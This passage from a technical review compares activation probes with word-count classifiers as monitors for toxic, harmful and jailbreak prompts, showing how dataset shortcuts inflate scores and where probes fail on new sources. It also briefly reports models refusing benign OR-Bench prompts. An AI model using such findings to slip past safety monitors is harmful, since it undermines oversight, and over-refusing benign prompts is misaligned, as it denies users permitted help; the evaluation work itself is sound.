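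An F1 of 0.51 and an AUROC of 0.90 describe about the same performance, although the F1 looks much worse. If 8% of texts are toxic and the scores of each class follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.90 can reach an F1 of at most 0.53. One with an AUROC of 0.976, as the Qwen-7B probe has, can reach about 0.77.

*Do You Really Need a GPU* concludes that the toxicity dataset, not the model, is the bottleneck because the score stays at 0.51 as the vocabulary grows. That inference is weak, since the plateau shows a limit on counting words and word pairs. If the toxicity texts resemble Lee and Kondor's, a classifier on activations could score well above 0.51.

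#### The number of labels

The size of the gap also depends on how many labelled examples each classifier gets. Lee and Kondor stress that a ported probe needs no labels on the new model, and compare it with word-count classifiers trained on 25, 100 or 500 labels. This comparison favours the probe, because the original probe was also trained on labels, and a word-count classifier can use those same labels for every model since it doesn't use activations. Anyone who has the Qwen probe's training data can train a word-count classifier on all of it.

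Lee and Kondor also trained probes from scratch on small numbers of labels, and these are the right probes to compare with a word-count classifier trained on the same number of labels.

| Task (AUROC) | Labels | Word counts | New probe, Qwen-3B | New probe, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 25 | 0.668 | 0.705 | 0.685 |
| Toxicity | 500 | 0.836 | 0.896 | 0.912 |
| Sentiment | 25 | 0.542 | 0.780 | 0.846 |
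| Sentiment | 500 | 0.710 | 0.958 | 0.975 |

With 25 labels, word counts and probes differ on toxicity by no more than the variation between random subsamples, which was 0.04 to 0.07. By 500 labels, the probes score higher. With all the labels, word counts reach 0.904, well below the Qwen-7B probe's 0.976, so the probe's advantage on toxicity isn't only that it needs fewer examples. On sentiment, the probes score far higher from the start. Word counts also improve most on sentiment when trained on the full set, rising from 0.710 at 500 labels to 0.845.

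On jailbreak detection, by contrast, the word counts averaged 0.842 with only 25 labels and 0.934 with 100, although the score at 25 varied widely with the sample. They probably do well here because users copy jailbreak prompts from one another, so the same phrases recur.

### Classes that share vocabulary

If the word-count classifier succeeds because the two classes are worded differently, its scores should fall when both classes use similar words. Lee and Kondor tested this by changing the test sets without retraining the classifiers. In one version, they removed every test example containing any of the 50 single words most predictive for the word-count classifier. In another, they chose equal numbers of positive and negative examples with similar vocabulary.

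On toxicity, the word counts scored 0.904 on the ordinary test set, 0.751 without the 50 words and 0.706 on the matched set. The probe ported to Qwen-3B scored 0.951, 0.969 and 0.852 on the same three tests. Both scored lower on the matched set than on the ordinary one, and the gap between them grew from 0.05 to 0.15.

Removing the 50 words is a harsh test of the word counts because the words came from the word-count classifier's weights. It takes away the examples that are easiest for the word counts, but not necessarily those easiest for the probe. The matched set is fairer, but matching by vocabulary left some information in the wording. Word counts still scored between 0.706 and 0.831 on the four tasks, well above chance.

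The jailbreaking examples came from ToxicChat, a collection of user messages to a chatbot. Every jailbreak in the test set contained at least one of the 50 words, so removing the examples with those words left no jailbreaks to detect. On the matched set, the word counts scored 0.828 and the ported probe 0.778. Vocabulary matching lowered both scores by about 0.15 and the word counts stayed slightly ahead, so a harder test doesn't always favour the probe.

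The gap between probes and text classifiers is much clearer on XSTest, where, unlike in the matched sets, people wrote the safe and unsafe prompts to share alarming words. When Tsatsos tested both on types of prompt absent from training, the four probes beat the best text classifier by average margins of 0.15 to 0.20. Each probe won on all eight groups of prompts, but these 32 wins aren't independent because the four models processed the same prompts.

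Across groups, the text scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 for character sequences and from 0.52 to 0.96 for words with word pairs. Prompt length averaged 0.508 but ranged from 0.21 to 0.83, so an average near chance can hide a cue that works in one group and works backwards in another. A single held-out group would be a poor basis for judging the gap, because text could look useless or nearly sufficient depending on the group.

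### Test prompts from another source

Word-count classifiers do much worse when the test prompts come from a source that wasn't in the training set. In *Do You Really Need a GPU*, the same kind of text classifier reached an F1 of 0.962 on jailbreaks from the training source but never more than 0.392 when the source changed. About 97% of the prompts in the second test set were jailbreaks, so at 0.392 the classifier caught only about a quarter of them. It also scored lower with all 20,000 terms (0.303) than with a smaller selection, which suggests that many of the extra terms were specific to the training source.

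Probes can fail in the same way, as Wang and colleagues found when they tested theirs on harmful-request datasets not used in training. A change of source therefore doesn't necessarily favour probes, and finding out how the gap changes requires testing both classifiers on the new prompts.

Tsatsos trained both on all 450 XSTest prompts and applied them unchanged to OR-Bench, whose hard prompts sound harmful but are labelled benign. The text classifier scored 0.640 at telling the hard prompts from the toxic ones. The table gives the figures for each probe. Its last two rows use the probe's default threshold, an estimated probability of 0.5.

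| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, probe AUROC | 0.878 | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.931 |
| Margin over text (0.728) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| OR-Bench, probe AUROC | 0.747 | 0.669 | 0.702 | 0.840 |
| Margin over text (0.640) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Toxic prompts flagged | 67% | 59% | 70% | 81% |
| Hard benign prompts flagged | 29% | 35% | 42% | 29% |

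The text classifier's score fell by 0.09 from XSTest to OR-Bench, and the probes' scores fell by between 0.09 and 0.24. One possible explanation is that part of the probes' advantage on XSTest came from recognising its particular kinds of harmless prompt, such as figures of speech, which OR-Bench was not designed to reproduce.

A monitor with an AUROC of this size can flag more benign prompts than toxic ones. OR-Bench has about twice as many hard benign prompts as toxic ones. At the default threshold, the Llama probe flagged about 390 toxic prompts and 460 benign ones there, and the Qwen2.5-14B probe about 460 and 550. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the probes caught only 19 to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts.

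When the same probes had to distinguish the same toxic OR-Bench prompts from ordinary Alpaca instructions instead, every probe's AUROC was between 0.944 and 0.998. The same classifier can therefore have an AUROC of 0.669 or of at least 0.944, depending on which prompts the researcher chose as benign.

The margin of only 0.03 on Llama-3.1-8B may also reflect that base model more than probes on Llama in general. Tsatsos trained separate probes on XSTest using the instruction-tuned versions of the four models. On OR-Bench they reached 0.735, 0.752, 0.815 and 0.871, beating the text classifier by 0.10, 0.11, 0.18 and 0.23. These margins are more relevant to a monitor because companies deploy instruction-tuned models, although Tsatsos ran the models on raw prompts outside their chat format.

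The text classifier's 0.640 measures how well the wording patterns it learned from XSTest predict labels in OR-Bench. A text classifier trained on OR-Bench itself could score much higher, so 0.640 is not evidence that OR-Bench is free of shortcuts. The comparison with the probes is still fair, since both learned from the same 450 prompts.

#### Conversations with serious consequences

McKenzie and colleagues compared word counts with probes on a related task, detecting conversations in which a mistake could have serious consequences. They trained on about 8,000 synthetic texts and tested on six existing datasets, which included medical transcripts, tool-use dialogues and messages about mental health. Their word-count classifier, a support-vector machine on TF-IDF weights, performed "significantly worse" than their attention probe, which averaged an AUROC of 0.916 across the six datasets.

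An attention probe reads every token. It has two weight vectors, one of which scores each token while the other decides how much that token's score counts:

s = Σ αᵢ (v·xᵢ), where αᵢ = e^(q·xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(q·xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the activation at token i, v is the scoring vector, and q is the vector that sets the weights αᵢ, which sum to 1. This probe is more flexible than a linear probe on a single vector, but that explains little of the gap, since averaging the activations over all tokens did nearly as well.

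Several features of the experiment put word counts at a disadvantage. The training texts were in four languages, with 4,862 in English and 1,000 to 1,100 each in Hindi, German and French. A word-count classifier has to learn the relevant vocabulary separately in each language, while a multilingual model may represent a danger to life similarly in all of them. GPT-4o wrote the training texts from pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations on the same topic, which would make topic words less useful, and the researchers then filtered out texts dominated by telltale words. The test data came from entirely different sources.

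The gap therefore shows that the word counts didn't generalise from this training set, but wording could still be a good guide to the stakes within any one of the six datasets. On one of them, the medical dialogues in MTS Dialog, a probe that used only the highest-scoring token did nearly as well as the attention probe, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes there may depend on specific words. They also found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment data improved their probes considerably. Giving the word-count classifier the same examples would show how much of its deficit came from the change of source.

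Even when a probe beats word counts by a wide margin, a text classifier may be able to get the same information. All the models McKenzie and colleagues studied started from the same text, and the probe's advantage is that a language model has already processed it. Other classifiers can also benefit from a language model's processing, without access to the monitored model's activations. When McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to judge each conversation, it averaged 0.929, slightly above the probe trained on its own activations.

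## Finding the words and phrasings that give away the label

When a word-count classifier scores well, the harmful and benign prompts must differ in wording, and the next step is to find the words and phrases responsible. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* attributes its high text-only scores on toxicity and jailbreaking to slurs, injection patterns and harmful keywords. Ranking terms by how strongly they predict the label is one way to check such a claim, and it may reveal unexpected cues.

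The example collection again has 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful. "Hack" occurs in 40 prompts, 38 of them harmful. "Write" occurs in 400, and this time 260 of those are harmful.

### Reading the weights

The quickest way to list the cues is to sort the logistic regression's vocabulary by weight. Large positive weights push a prompt towards "harmful" and large negative ones towards "benign".

With TF-IDF inputs this order is slightly off, because rare terms have larger values. At equal weights, one "hack" would move the score more than twice as far as one "write". Ranking each term by its part in the gap between the classes corrects for this:

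contribution(t) = w(t) · (average value of t in harmful prompts − average value in benign prompts)

These contributions add up to the difference between the average scores of harmful and benign prompts. Ranking terms by contribution rather than by weight moves a term with a huge weight down the list if it occurs in only three prompts, and moves a term with a modest weight up if it occurs in half of them.

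Correlated terms share weight, which can hide a strong cue. A classifier on words and word pairs splits "without getting caught" into five terms: "without", "getting", "caught", "without getting" and "getting caught". Suppose these terms always occur together, with equal values. Then only the sum of their weights affects the predictions, and the penalty ½‖w‖² is smallest when the weights are equal. A single weight of 5 gives a penalty of 12.5, while five weights of 1 give 2.5. In a list ranked by weight, the phrase therefore appears as five entries of 1, all below a single word with a weight of 2. Removing one of the five and refitting would barely change the score, because the weights of the other four would increase to compensate. Removing all five before refitting shows how much the score depends on the phrase.

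Character sequences are hard to interpret, since "ack" could come from "hack", "attack" or "package". Even where they give the best score, a second classifier trained on whole words gives a more readable list of the features that predict the label.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examines the top weights of a TF-IDF classifier that judges model outputs, not prompts. The highest-weighted terms were typical of instructions, and the classifier wrongly flagged outputs that merely resembled step-by-step guides. In a follow-up count, successful jailbreaks did not consistently contain such wording either. A list of top-weighted terms therefore needs a check on coverage, the share of harmful prompts that contain at least one of them. If only 5% of harmful prompts do, the listed terms can't explain an AUROC of 0.98.

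### Log-odds for each term

A weight depends on every other term in the classifier. A log-odds ratio looks at one term at a time and needs no fitting. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) uses it to find words typical of text that ChatGPT has edited. Applied to prompts, the calculation for each class is

p = (prompts containing the term + 1) / (prompts in the class + 1)

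and the log-odds ratio is

ln(p_harmful / (1 − p_harmful)) − ln(p_benign / (1 − p_benign))

The added 1s keep the ratio finite when a term never occurs in one class. Adding 2 to the denominator would also handle a term that occurs in every prompt. Counting prompts instead of occurrences suits this purpose because a prompt that repeats "bomb" ten times counts only once.

"Hack" gets 2.64, which means that the odds of meeting it are about 14 times higher in a harmful prompt. "Write" gets 1.02, or 2.8 times. A word that occurs in five harmful prompts and no benign ones gets 1.80 and so outranks "write", although five prompts are little evidence. Dividing the ratio by its standard deviation, roughly

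√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

discounts such words. Here a and b are the smoothed numbers of harmful prompts with and without the term, and c and d are the same for benign prompts. "Write" now comes out at 7.6, "hack" at 4.4 and the rare word at 1.7.

*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses a variant that counts occurrences and adds a small constant to each count. It computes the standardised score on two benchmarks and ranks each word by the lower of its two scores. The same method would work for harmful requests, where a term that scores high both for AdvBench against Alpaca and for HarmBench against Dolly is a cue that the two mixtures share. A term that scores high in only one is specific to that mixture.

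*Artificial Impressions* (2025) uses another variant, which replaces the constant with word frequencies from 10,000 real chat prompts and so gives less weight to common words. This weighting is useful for finding topics but less useful for finding shortcuts, because some shortcuts consist of common words.

### The single-word test

A log-odds ratio comes with no natural cutoff. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, supply one with a simple hypothesis test. Their starting assumption is that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label. If so, the harmful share among the prompts containing a word should equal the harmful share p0 in the whole collection, apart from chance. The test statistic is

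z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

where n is the number of prompts that contain the word and p̂ is the share of them that are harmful. (Gardner and colleagues count repeated occurrences separately.) With balanced classes p0 is 0.5. For "hack", p̂ is 0.95 and z = 0.45/0.079 = 5.7. For "write", p̂ is 0.65 and z = 0.15/0.025 = 6.0.

The test is one-sided, so finding words that give away the benign label means running it again with the classes swapped.

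#### Correcting for thousands of words

At a significance level of 0.01, a single test needs z above 2.33. At that cutoff, testing a vocabulary of 4,000 words would produce about 40 false alarms. Gardner and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. This raises the cutoff to 4.56 for 4,000 words, which "hack" and "write" both exceed, and to 4.96 for their own vocabulary of 28,000 words. The cutoff rises slowly with the number of tests, so word pairs can be tested too without raising it much.

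#### Why z mixes strength with frequency

With balanced classes, the formula simplifies to z = 2√n · (p̂ − 0.5). "Write" gets a higher z than "hack" because it occurs in ten times as many prompts, even though it is a much weaker sign of harm. A list sorted by z should therefore show n and p̂ as well.

| Word | Prompts | Harmful | Log-odds ratio | z | AUROC of the word alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
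| hack | 40 | 38 | 2.64 | 5.7 | 0.536 |
| write | 400 | 260 | 1.02 | 6.0 | 0.620 |
| a rare word | 5 | 5 | 1.80 | 2.2 | 0.505 |

The last column is the score of a classifier that checks only whether the word is present. This score is ½ plus half the difference between the shares of harmful and benign prompts that contain the word. "Write" predicts the label better across the collection because "hack" is absent from 960 of the 1,000 prompts.

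Gardner and colleagues found many cues of this kind in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The words "for" and "to" had the highest z for the "neither" label. Earlier studies ranked words by how concentrated they were in one class, a method that misses such words.

Language models trained on these data learned the cues. Gardner and colleagues gave a model single words as input and compared 50 words with high z for a label to 50 with low z. On SNLI, the model assigned the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words. On a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so these figures only roughly indicate how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

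Since z grows with √n, it also depends on the size of the collection. With 100 prompts instead of 1,000 and the same proportions, z would be about 1.9 for "write" and 1.8 for "hack", and neither word would be flagged. A short list of flagged words from a small collection is therefore weak evidence that the collection has no keyword shortcuts. *CKBP v2* (2023) reports 83 flagged words out of 3,852 in its dataset of commonsense statements and concludes that the effect on quality is minor, partly because the flagged words are not frequent. That may be right, but many cues that are each too weak to be flagged can still add up to a high AUROC. Measuring their combined effect requires a classifier that uses all the words together.

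#### Rare words and unbalanced classes

The formula assumes that n is large enough for p̂ to follow a bell curve. When n is too small and the classes are balanced, the test mostly errs by missing cues. At a cutoff of 4.56, a word must occur in at least 21 prompts to pass, even if every one of them is harmful.

With unbalanced classes, the error goes the other way. Suppose 7.5% of the texts are harmful and a word occurs in three texts, all harmful. Its z is 6.1, which is higher than that of "hack" and would correspond to a chance of less than one in a billion. The real chance is 0.075³, about one in 2,400, and a collection has so many rare words that some will probably score this high by chance. *CKBP v2* ignores words that occur fewer than 20 times.

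*Fishing for Exactness*, a paper on the statistics of word pairs, recommends Fisher's exact test as a more general solution. Most words in any body of text are rare, and the usual large-sample tests are unreliable for rare words. Fisher's exact test computes the probability directly from the four counts (harmful and benign prompts, with and without the word), holding the totals fixed.

### Separating trigger words from phrasing cues

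"Hack" and "write" are different kinds of cue. "Hack" is a trigger word, and "write" mostly marks a prompt as a command to produce text. Wang and colleagues draw the same distinction for probes, between trigger words and what they call instructional patterns, but they use edited prompts and don't fit classifiers to one kind of cue at a time. Doing so is cheap:

- A function-word classifier uses only articles, prepositions, pronouns, auxiliary verbs and question words, which carry little of the topic. It needs a word pattern that keeps "a" and "I".
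- An opening-word classifier uses only the first one to three words, such as "write a" or "how do I". It picks up commands against questions and stock openings.
- A length classifier uses only the number of characters.
- A masked classifier uses every word except those on a list of trigger words.

If the text keeps its final punctuation, it is worth adding a yes/no feature for a closing question mark. All the classifiers should use the same cross-validation folds as the full classifier.

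Masking trigger words with a placeholder turns the placeholder into a cue, since it occurs mostly in harmful prompts. It is better to remove the words from the vocabulary, along with their other forms and every word pair or character sequence that contains them. The classifier then needs refitting to show how well the remaining vocabulary predicts the label, because the drop in AUROC without refitting shows only how much the original classifier used the removed words.

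The trigger list, like any set of terms chosen using the labels, should come from the training folds or from outside the collection. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) uses a ready-made lexicon of 99 words that covers the harm categories of the benchmarks HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

A keyword list made without looking at the dataset will miss some cues. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited conversations that Anthropic released for safety training. In the helpful part of the dataset, crowdworkers asked a model for help, and in the harmful part they tried to make it say something harmful. As expected, food words such as "oregano" stood out in the helpful part, and slurs and crime words in the harmful part. But "Muslim" and "Jewish" were also more common in the harmful part, and "old", "young" and "American" in the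 helpful part. A list of crime words would leave these cues in place, and a classifier trained to separate the two parts could learn to treat mentions of a religion as a sign of harm.

The restricted classifiers' scores can't be treated as separate contributions to the full classifier's score, because the cues overlap. Suppose the full classifier scores 0.98, one using only the trigger words scores 0.85, and one with the trigger words masked scores 0.97. The trigger words predict the label fairly well, but removing them would hardly make the dataset harder to classify, since the remaining words predict the label almost as well as the full text.

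### The phrases that dominate AdvBench and HarmBench

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) lists the 40 most frequent single words, word pairs and word triples in AdvBench and HarmBench combined. It marks the terms that sound alarming and sorts them into inherent cues, such as "steal", which are alarming on their own, and contextual cues, such as "commit", which are alarming only with certain other words, such as "suicide".

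Alarming phrases increasingly dominate as the word sequences get longer. The frequent three-word sequences extend "steal" to "steal sensitive information", "steal confidential information" and "steal personal information", and "commit" to "commit identity theft" and "commit insider trading". They also include "hack government database".

Some of the phrases contain no alarming word. "Without", "getting" and "caught" are each neutral, but together they signal that the user wants to evade detection. They occur together so often that each ranks among the most frequent single words. A trigger list of single words would not contain them, so the masked classifier would still have this cue. Gardner and colleagues' test works unchanged on triples, and testing those would find the whole phrase.

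Phrasing also affects whether language models refuse a prompt. Zhang and colleagues deleted phrases such as "without getting caught" or "what steps" from OR-Bench prompts that are labelled benign but that models refuse. Refusal rates fell by 4 to 50 percentage points across eight models, although deleting the phrase also changes what the prompt asks for.

Golchin and Wetter list terms that are frequent in harmful prompts, but a frequent term doesn't necessarily predict the label. For example, they count "tutorial" and "step-by-step instructions" as cues, though benign instruction datasets may also contain plenty of requests for tutorials. A log-odds ratio against the benign collection would show whether a term predicts the label, and the result could differ between Alpaca and XSTest.

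Repetition also inflates the counts. Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% of AdvBench prompts nearly duplicate another prompt at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. HarmBench is much less repetitive, with 16% duplicated at that threshold.

The single-word test treats every prompt as independent, so near-duplicates make z too large. If the 40 prompts with "hack" were ten requests in four versions each, the effective n would be 10 and z would be 2.8, well below the cutoff. Grouping near-duplicates and counting each group once fixes this.

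### Word lists read from a probe

Researchers can rank words by the score a linear probe gives to the activations at each token, even though the probe has no weight for each word. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, did this with 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each kind of harm, such as weapons or employment scams. They trained each probe on attention-layer outputs for ten harmful prompts and ten from Alpaca. They then ran 300 texts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing toxicity, through the model and ranked the words for five kinds of harm.

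The top ten words for employment scams at layer 11 included "culprit" and "website", which plausibly relate to the topic, but also "say", "top", "high" and "stopped". Shah and colleagues suggest that the probes may capture patterns of usage in the training data instead of explicit harm.

The lists for weapons at layer 16 and data theft at layer 19 share nine of their ten words, including "the", "spokesman", "Talal", "Halifax" and "Fairfield". The names probably come from a few news-like texts. An activation reflects the preceding text as well as the current word, so "Halifax" may score high more because of its sentence than because of the name. The rare-word problem also applies here, since the score of a word that occurs only once depends on a single sentence.

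The overlap also fits Shah and colleagues' finding that the 55 weight vectors point in nearly the same direction, which they interpret as a dominant direction for harmfulness. But every probe had to separate its harmful prompts from Alpaca, so part of the shared direction may reflect features peculiar to Alpaca.

Other high scores look like simple reactions to trigger words. One probe gave "weapon" 0.92 in a sentence about a chef's kitchen tools, and "threat" scored 0.85 in a thunderstorm forecast.

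Zhang and colleagues found that such a ranking depends heavily on the surrounding text. They computed a direction associated with refusal in Qwen3.5-4B, appended each of 71,583 words to 48 benign prompts that the model tends to refuse, and measured how far each word moved the activations along that direction. Two halves of the 48 prompts gave nearly the same ranking (correlation 0.95). But 40 benign prompts that the model almost always answers gave a very different one (0.32), and "bomb" fell from the 97th percentile to the 70th. A word list from a probe therefore applies to the kind of prompt used to make it, whereas a word-count classifier gives a word the same weight in every prompt.

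### When a high-scoring word is real evidence of harm

Gardner and colleagues consider every correlation between a single word and the label spurious. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews, which usually signals praise but can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader wouldn't decide on that word alone. They grant that the correlation is useful if the goal is only to classify reviews.

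In a dataset of harmful requests, the same word can be a problem for one purpose and not for another. The word "steal" is a confounder if someone claims that a probe has found a model's concept of harm, but it is legitimate evidence for a monitor if it predicts harm in the traffic the monitor will see.

In the example collection, half the prompts are harmful and "hack" is 19 times as common in harmful prompts as in benign ones, so 95% of the prompts containing it are harmful. If one request in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic, and "hack" is still 19 times as common in harmful requests, only about 2% of the requests containing it would be harmful. The word is evidence of harm in both cases, but the 95% came mostly from making half the collection harmful.

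A word's rank doesn't show whether the word describes the harm or merely appears alongside it. To find out, someone has to read prompts from both classes that contain the word and ask whether the request would still be harmful if it were worded differently. In "steal credit card details", "steal" describes the harmful act, so a paraphrase would need another word for it. "Write" is a shortcut because replacing it with "draft" doesn't change the harm.

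## How the way a collection is assembled creates the shortcuts

"Write" and "without getting caught" predict the harmful label because of decisions people made while assembling the prompts. Most of these decisions suited the original purpose. Zou, Wang and colleagues built AdvBench to measure how often an attack gets a model to comply, which needs prompts that models normally refuse but no benign ones. The shortcuts become a problem when someone adds benign prompts from elsewhere and fits a classifier to the mixture.

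### A separate source for each label

The easiest way to get two classes is to take the harmful prompts from one place and the benign ones from another, and researchers still do this. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 prompts from AdvBench and 450 from Alpaca. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) uses 128 prompts pooled from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, HarmBench and a 2023 red-teaming competition, and 128 from Alpaca. Both papers look for a direction associated with refusal, not harm, and both follow a method from Arditi and colleagues (2024). Like Schwarz's probes, this method subtracts the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, so the direction also includes anything else that distinguishes AdvBench from Alpaca.

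A prompt's source can predict its label even in a large and varied benchmark. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin combined 105,034 prompts from 17 collections, 11 of which contain only one label. A classifier given only a prompt's collection, which always predicted that collection's more common label, would be right about 90% of the time. Some collections are also very easy to recognise. Mosscap consists of attempts to extract a password, and Fomin gave all 10,114 of its prompts the same system prompt, which contains the password. A word-count classifier with access to the system prompt could identify a fifth of the malicious examples from the password alone.

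#### Leave-one-dataset-out results

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation removes this advantage by training on all collections but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating for each collection. Fomin compared it with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the collections before splitting them.

| Model (AUROC) | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
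| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, the share of malicious-benign pairs ranked in the wrong order rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. The Llama probe reached 0.997 on the official test sets that come with six of the collections. Testing on new prompts from familiar sources therefore doesn't reveal the problem.

Part of the gap may be an artefact of pooling. Under leave-one-dataset-out, a different classifier scores each collection, so the pooled AUROC often compares a malicious prompt scored by one classifier with a benign prompt scored by another. If one classifier gives higher scores overall, some of these pairs come out in the wrong order even if each classifier ranks its own test prompts well. This probably explains only a little of the gap. For a related probe, Fomin averaged the AUROCs computed within each mixed collection,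 where one classifier scores both classes, and got 0.867, against 0.838 pooled.

Results for single collections vary more than the averages suggest. At the default threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe flagged 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench when each was held out of training. The threshold accounts for some of HarmBench's low figure. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) ranked each held-out collection's malicious prompts against one fixed pool of benign prompts. On the same Llama model, HarmBench's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was about 0.81. The definition of harm probably matters too. HarmBench includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which may be illegal to fulfil but don't sound dangerous, and a probe trained mostly on attacks and violent or criminal requests is unlikely to flag them. A probe can therefore score poorly on a held-out collection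 because the collection defines harm differently, even if the probe didn't rely on a shortcut.

The figure for AdvBench has the opposite problem, because some of the other collections resemble it. *HarmBench* (2024) states that its standard requests are modeled on earlier datasets, including AdvBench. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Golchin and Wetter list JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench among the key derivatives of AdvBench and HarmBench. Holding out one of these collections while training on the others is therefore a weaker test than it looks.

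#### Features that depend on one collection

Fomin also looked for the parts of the classifier that depended on particular collections. To get readable features, he used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of many features of which only a few are active at once. He then refitted the classifier without each collection in turn and computed

r = min over i of (w₋ᵢ / w)

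where w is a feature's weight in the full classifier and w₋ᵢ its weight after refitting without collection i. A feature with r near 1 keeps its weight whichever collection is missing. One with r near 0 loses it, and one with a negative r changes sides.

With a cutoff of 0.5, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama depended on one collection, as did 22 of 50 on Gemma. The Llama count falls to 7 with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 28 with 0.7, so the exact number means little. Six of the 14 Llama features were noticeably more active on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so checking which class a feature favours would not have flagged them. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when a single mixed collection was left out.

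Removing all 14 of these features changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points. Fomin attributes this to redundancy, since other features carry the same information, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between the two evaluations. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source collection with 96.6% accuracy from the sparse features and 89.1% from the raw activations. Information about the source is evidently spread too widely for removing 14 features to make much difference.

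#### Checking with word counts

The same calculation works on a word-count classifier and takes seconds. The researcher refits the classifier, leaving out one collection at a time, and lists the terms whose weights fall sharply. A term that occurs in only one collection always gets r = 0, because it no longer appears in the training data once that collection is removed. The list will therefore mix a collection's quirks with real kinds of harm that no other collection covers, and the researcher has to read the prompts to tell them apart.

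If a dataset combines only two collections, one harmful and one harmless, leaving one out leaves a single class, so the most informative test is to compare prompts that share a label. If a word-count classifier can tell Alpaca from Dolly about as well as it can tell AdvBench from Alpaca, then differences between sources are enough to produce that score, even when the prompts don't differ in harmfulness.

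Another test applies the harm classifier itself to two benign collections, where a good detector should score near 0.5. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports this test for two probes.

| AUROC | Probe at a middle layer | Probe at an early layer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful against benign, same benchmark | 0.933 | 0.643 |
| One harmless collection against another | 0.792 | 0.866 |

The early-layer probe was better at telling harmless collections apart than at detecting harm. The middle-layer probe detected harm but also responded strongly to the collection a request came from.

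How much source information a probe contains depends on the model. David and Fomin learned a direction from all sources but one, then measured how well it separated the malicious prompts of the remaining source. The AUROC was 0.93 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 on Qwen3.5-9B, but 0.74 on Gemma-4-12B, where malicious prompts from different sources pointed in different directions. How well a collection works may therefore vary between models.

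### Harmful prompts grown from a few examples

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* describes how Zou, Wang and colleagues made AdvBench's harmful instructions. They wrote 50 themselves. In each round they drew five of these at random, showed them to Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, a model without safety training, and asked for ten new ones. Producing the 520 instructions in the released file takes at least 52 rounds, so each hand-written example appeared in about five prompts on average.

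This procedure makes repetition likely. Each round starts from the hand-written examples rather than the model's earlier output, so a later round can repeat an earlier one. The paper does not mention removing near-duplicates.

The 15 instructions printed as samples already look alike. Four start with "Create", including two that start with "Create a tutorial on how to", and three start with "Develop".

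Golchin and Wetter measured the repetition by computing the similarity of every pair of prompts. They counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a threshold.

| | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated at 0.99 | over 11% | |
| Duplicated at 0.95 | over 45% | |
| Duplicated at 0.85 | about 89% | 16% |
| Duplicated at 0.85, GSM8K sample of equal size | about 6% | 3.5% |

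The comparison with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, exaggerates the contrast because each maths problem has its own names, objects and numbers, while short commands about crime resemble each other even when people write them independently. HarmBench is a fairer comparison because it also consists largely of short harmful requests. Its figure is 16% and AdvBench's is 89%, which suggests that most of AdvBench's repetition comes from the way it was generated.

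Repetition puts near-copies of training prompts in the test set. With a random 80/20 split, a test prompt's only near-copy has an 80% chance of being in the training set, and if the prompt has several, the chance that at least one is there is higher. At least 36% of the AdvBench prompts in the test set would therefore nearly repeat a training prompt at the 0.95 threshold, and at least 71% at the 0.85 threshold.

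Stanford researchers built Alpaca in a similar way, having an OpenAI model write its 52,002 instructions starting from 175 examples written by people. A classifier trained on AdvBench and Alpaca can therefore succeed partly by telling one model's phrasing from another's. Databricks employees wrote Dolly and researchers wrote HarmBench by hand, so neither has this problem, but each reflects its writers' habits.

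When a collection is built from seed examples, a word-count classifier gives heavy weight to stock phrases such as "tutorial on how to" and "step-by-step". Its learning curve also flattens early, because a hundred prompts already contain most of the phrases. The similarity search and grouped folds described earlier will expose the repetition.

### Benign prompts without sensitive topics

Most prompts in Alpaca and Dolly have nothing to do with weapons, drugs or crime. When one of these datasets supplies all the benign prompts, the topic alone predicts the label.

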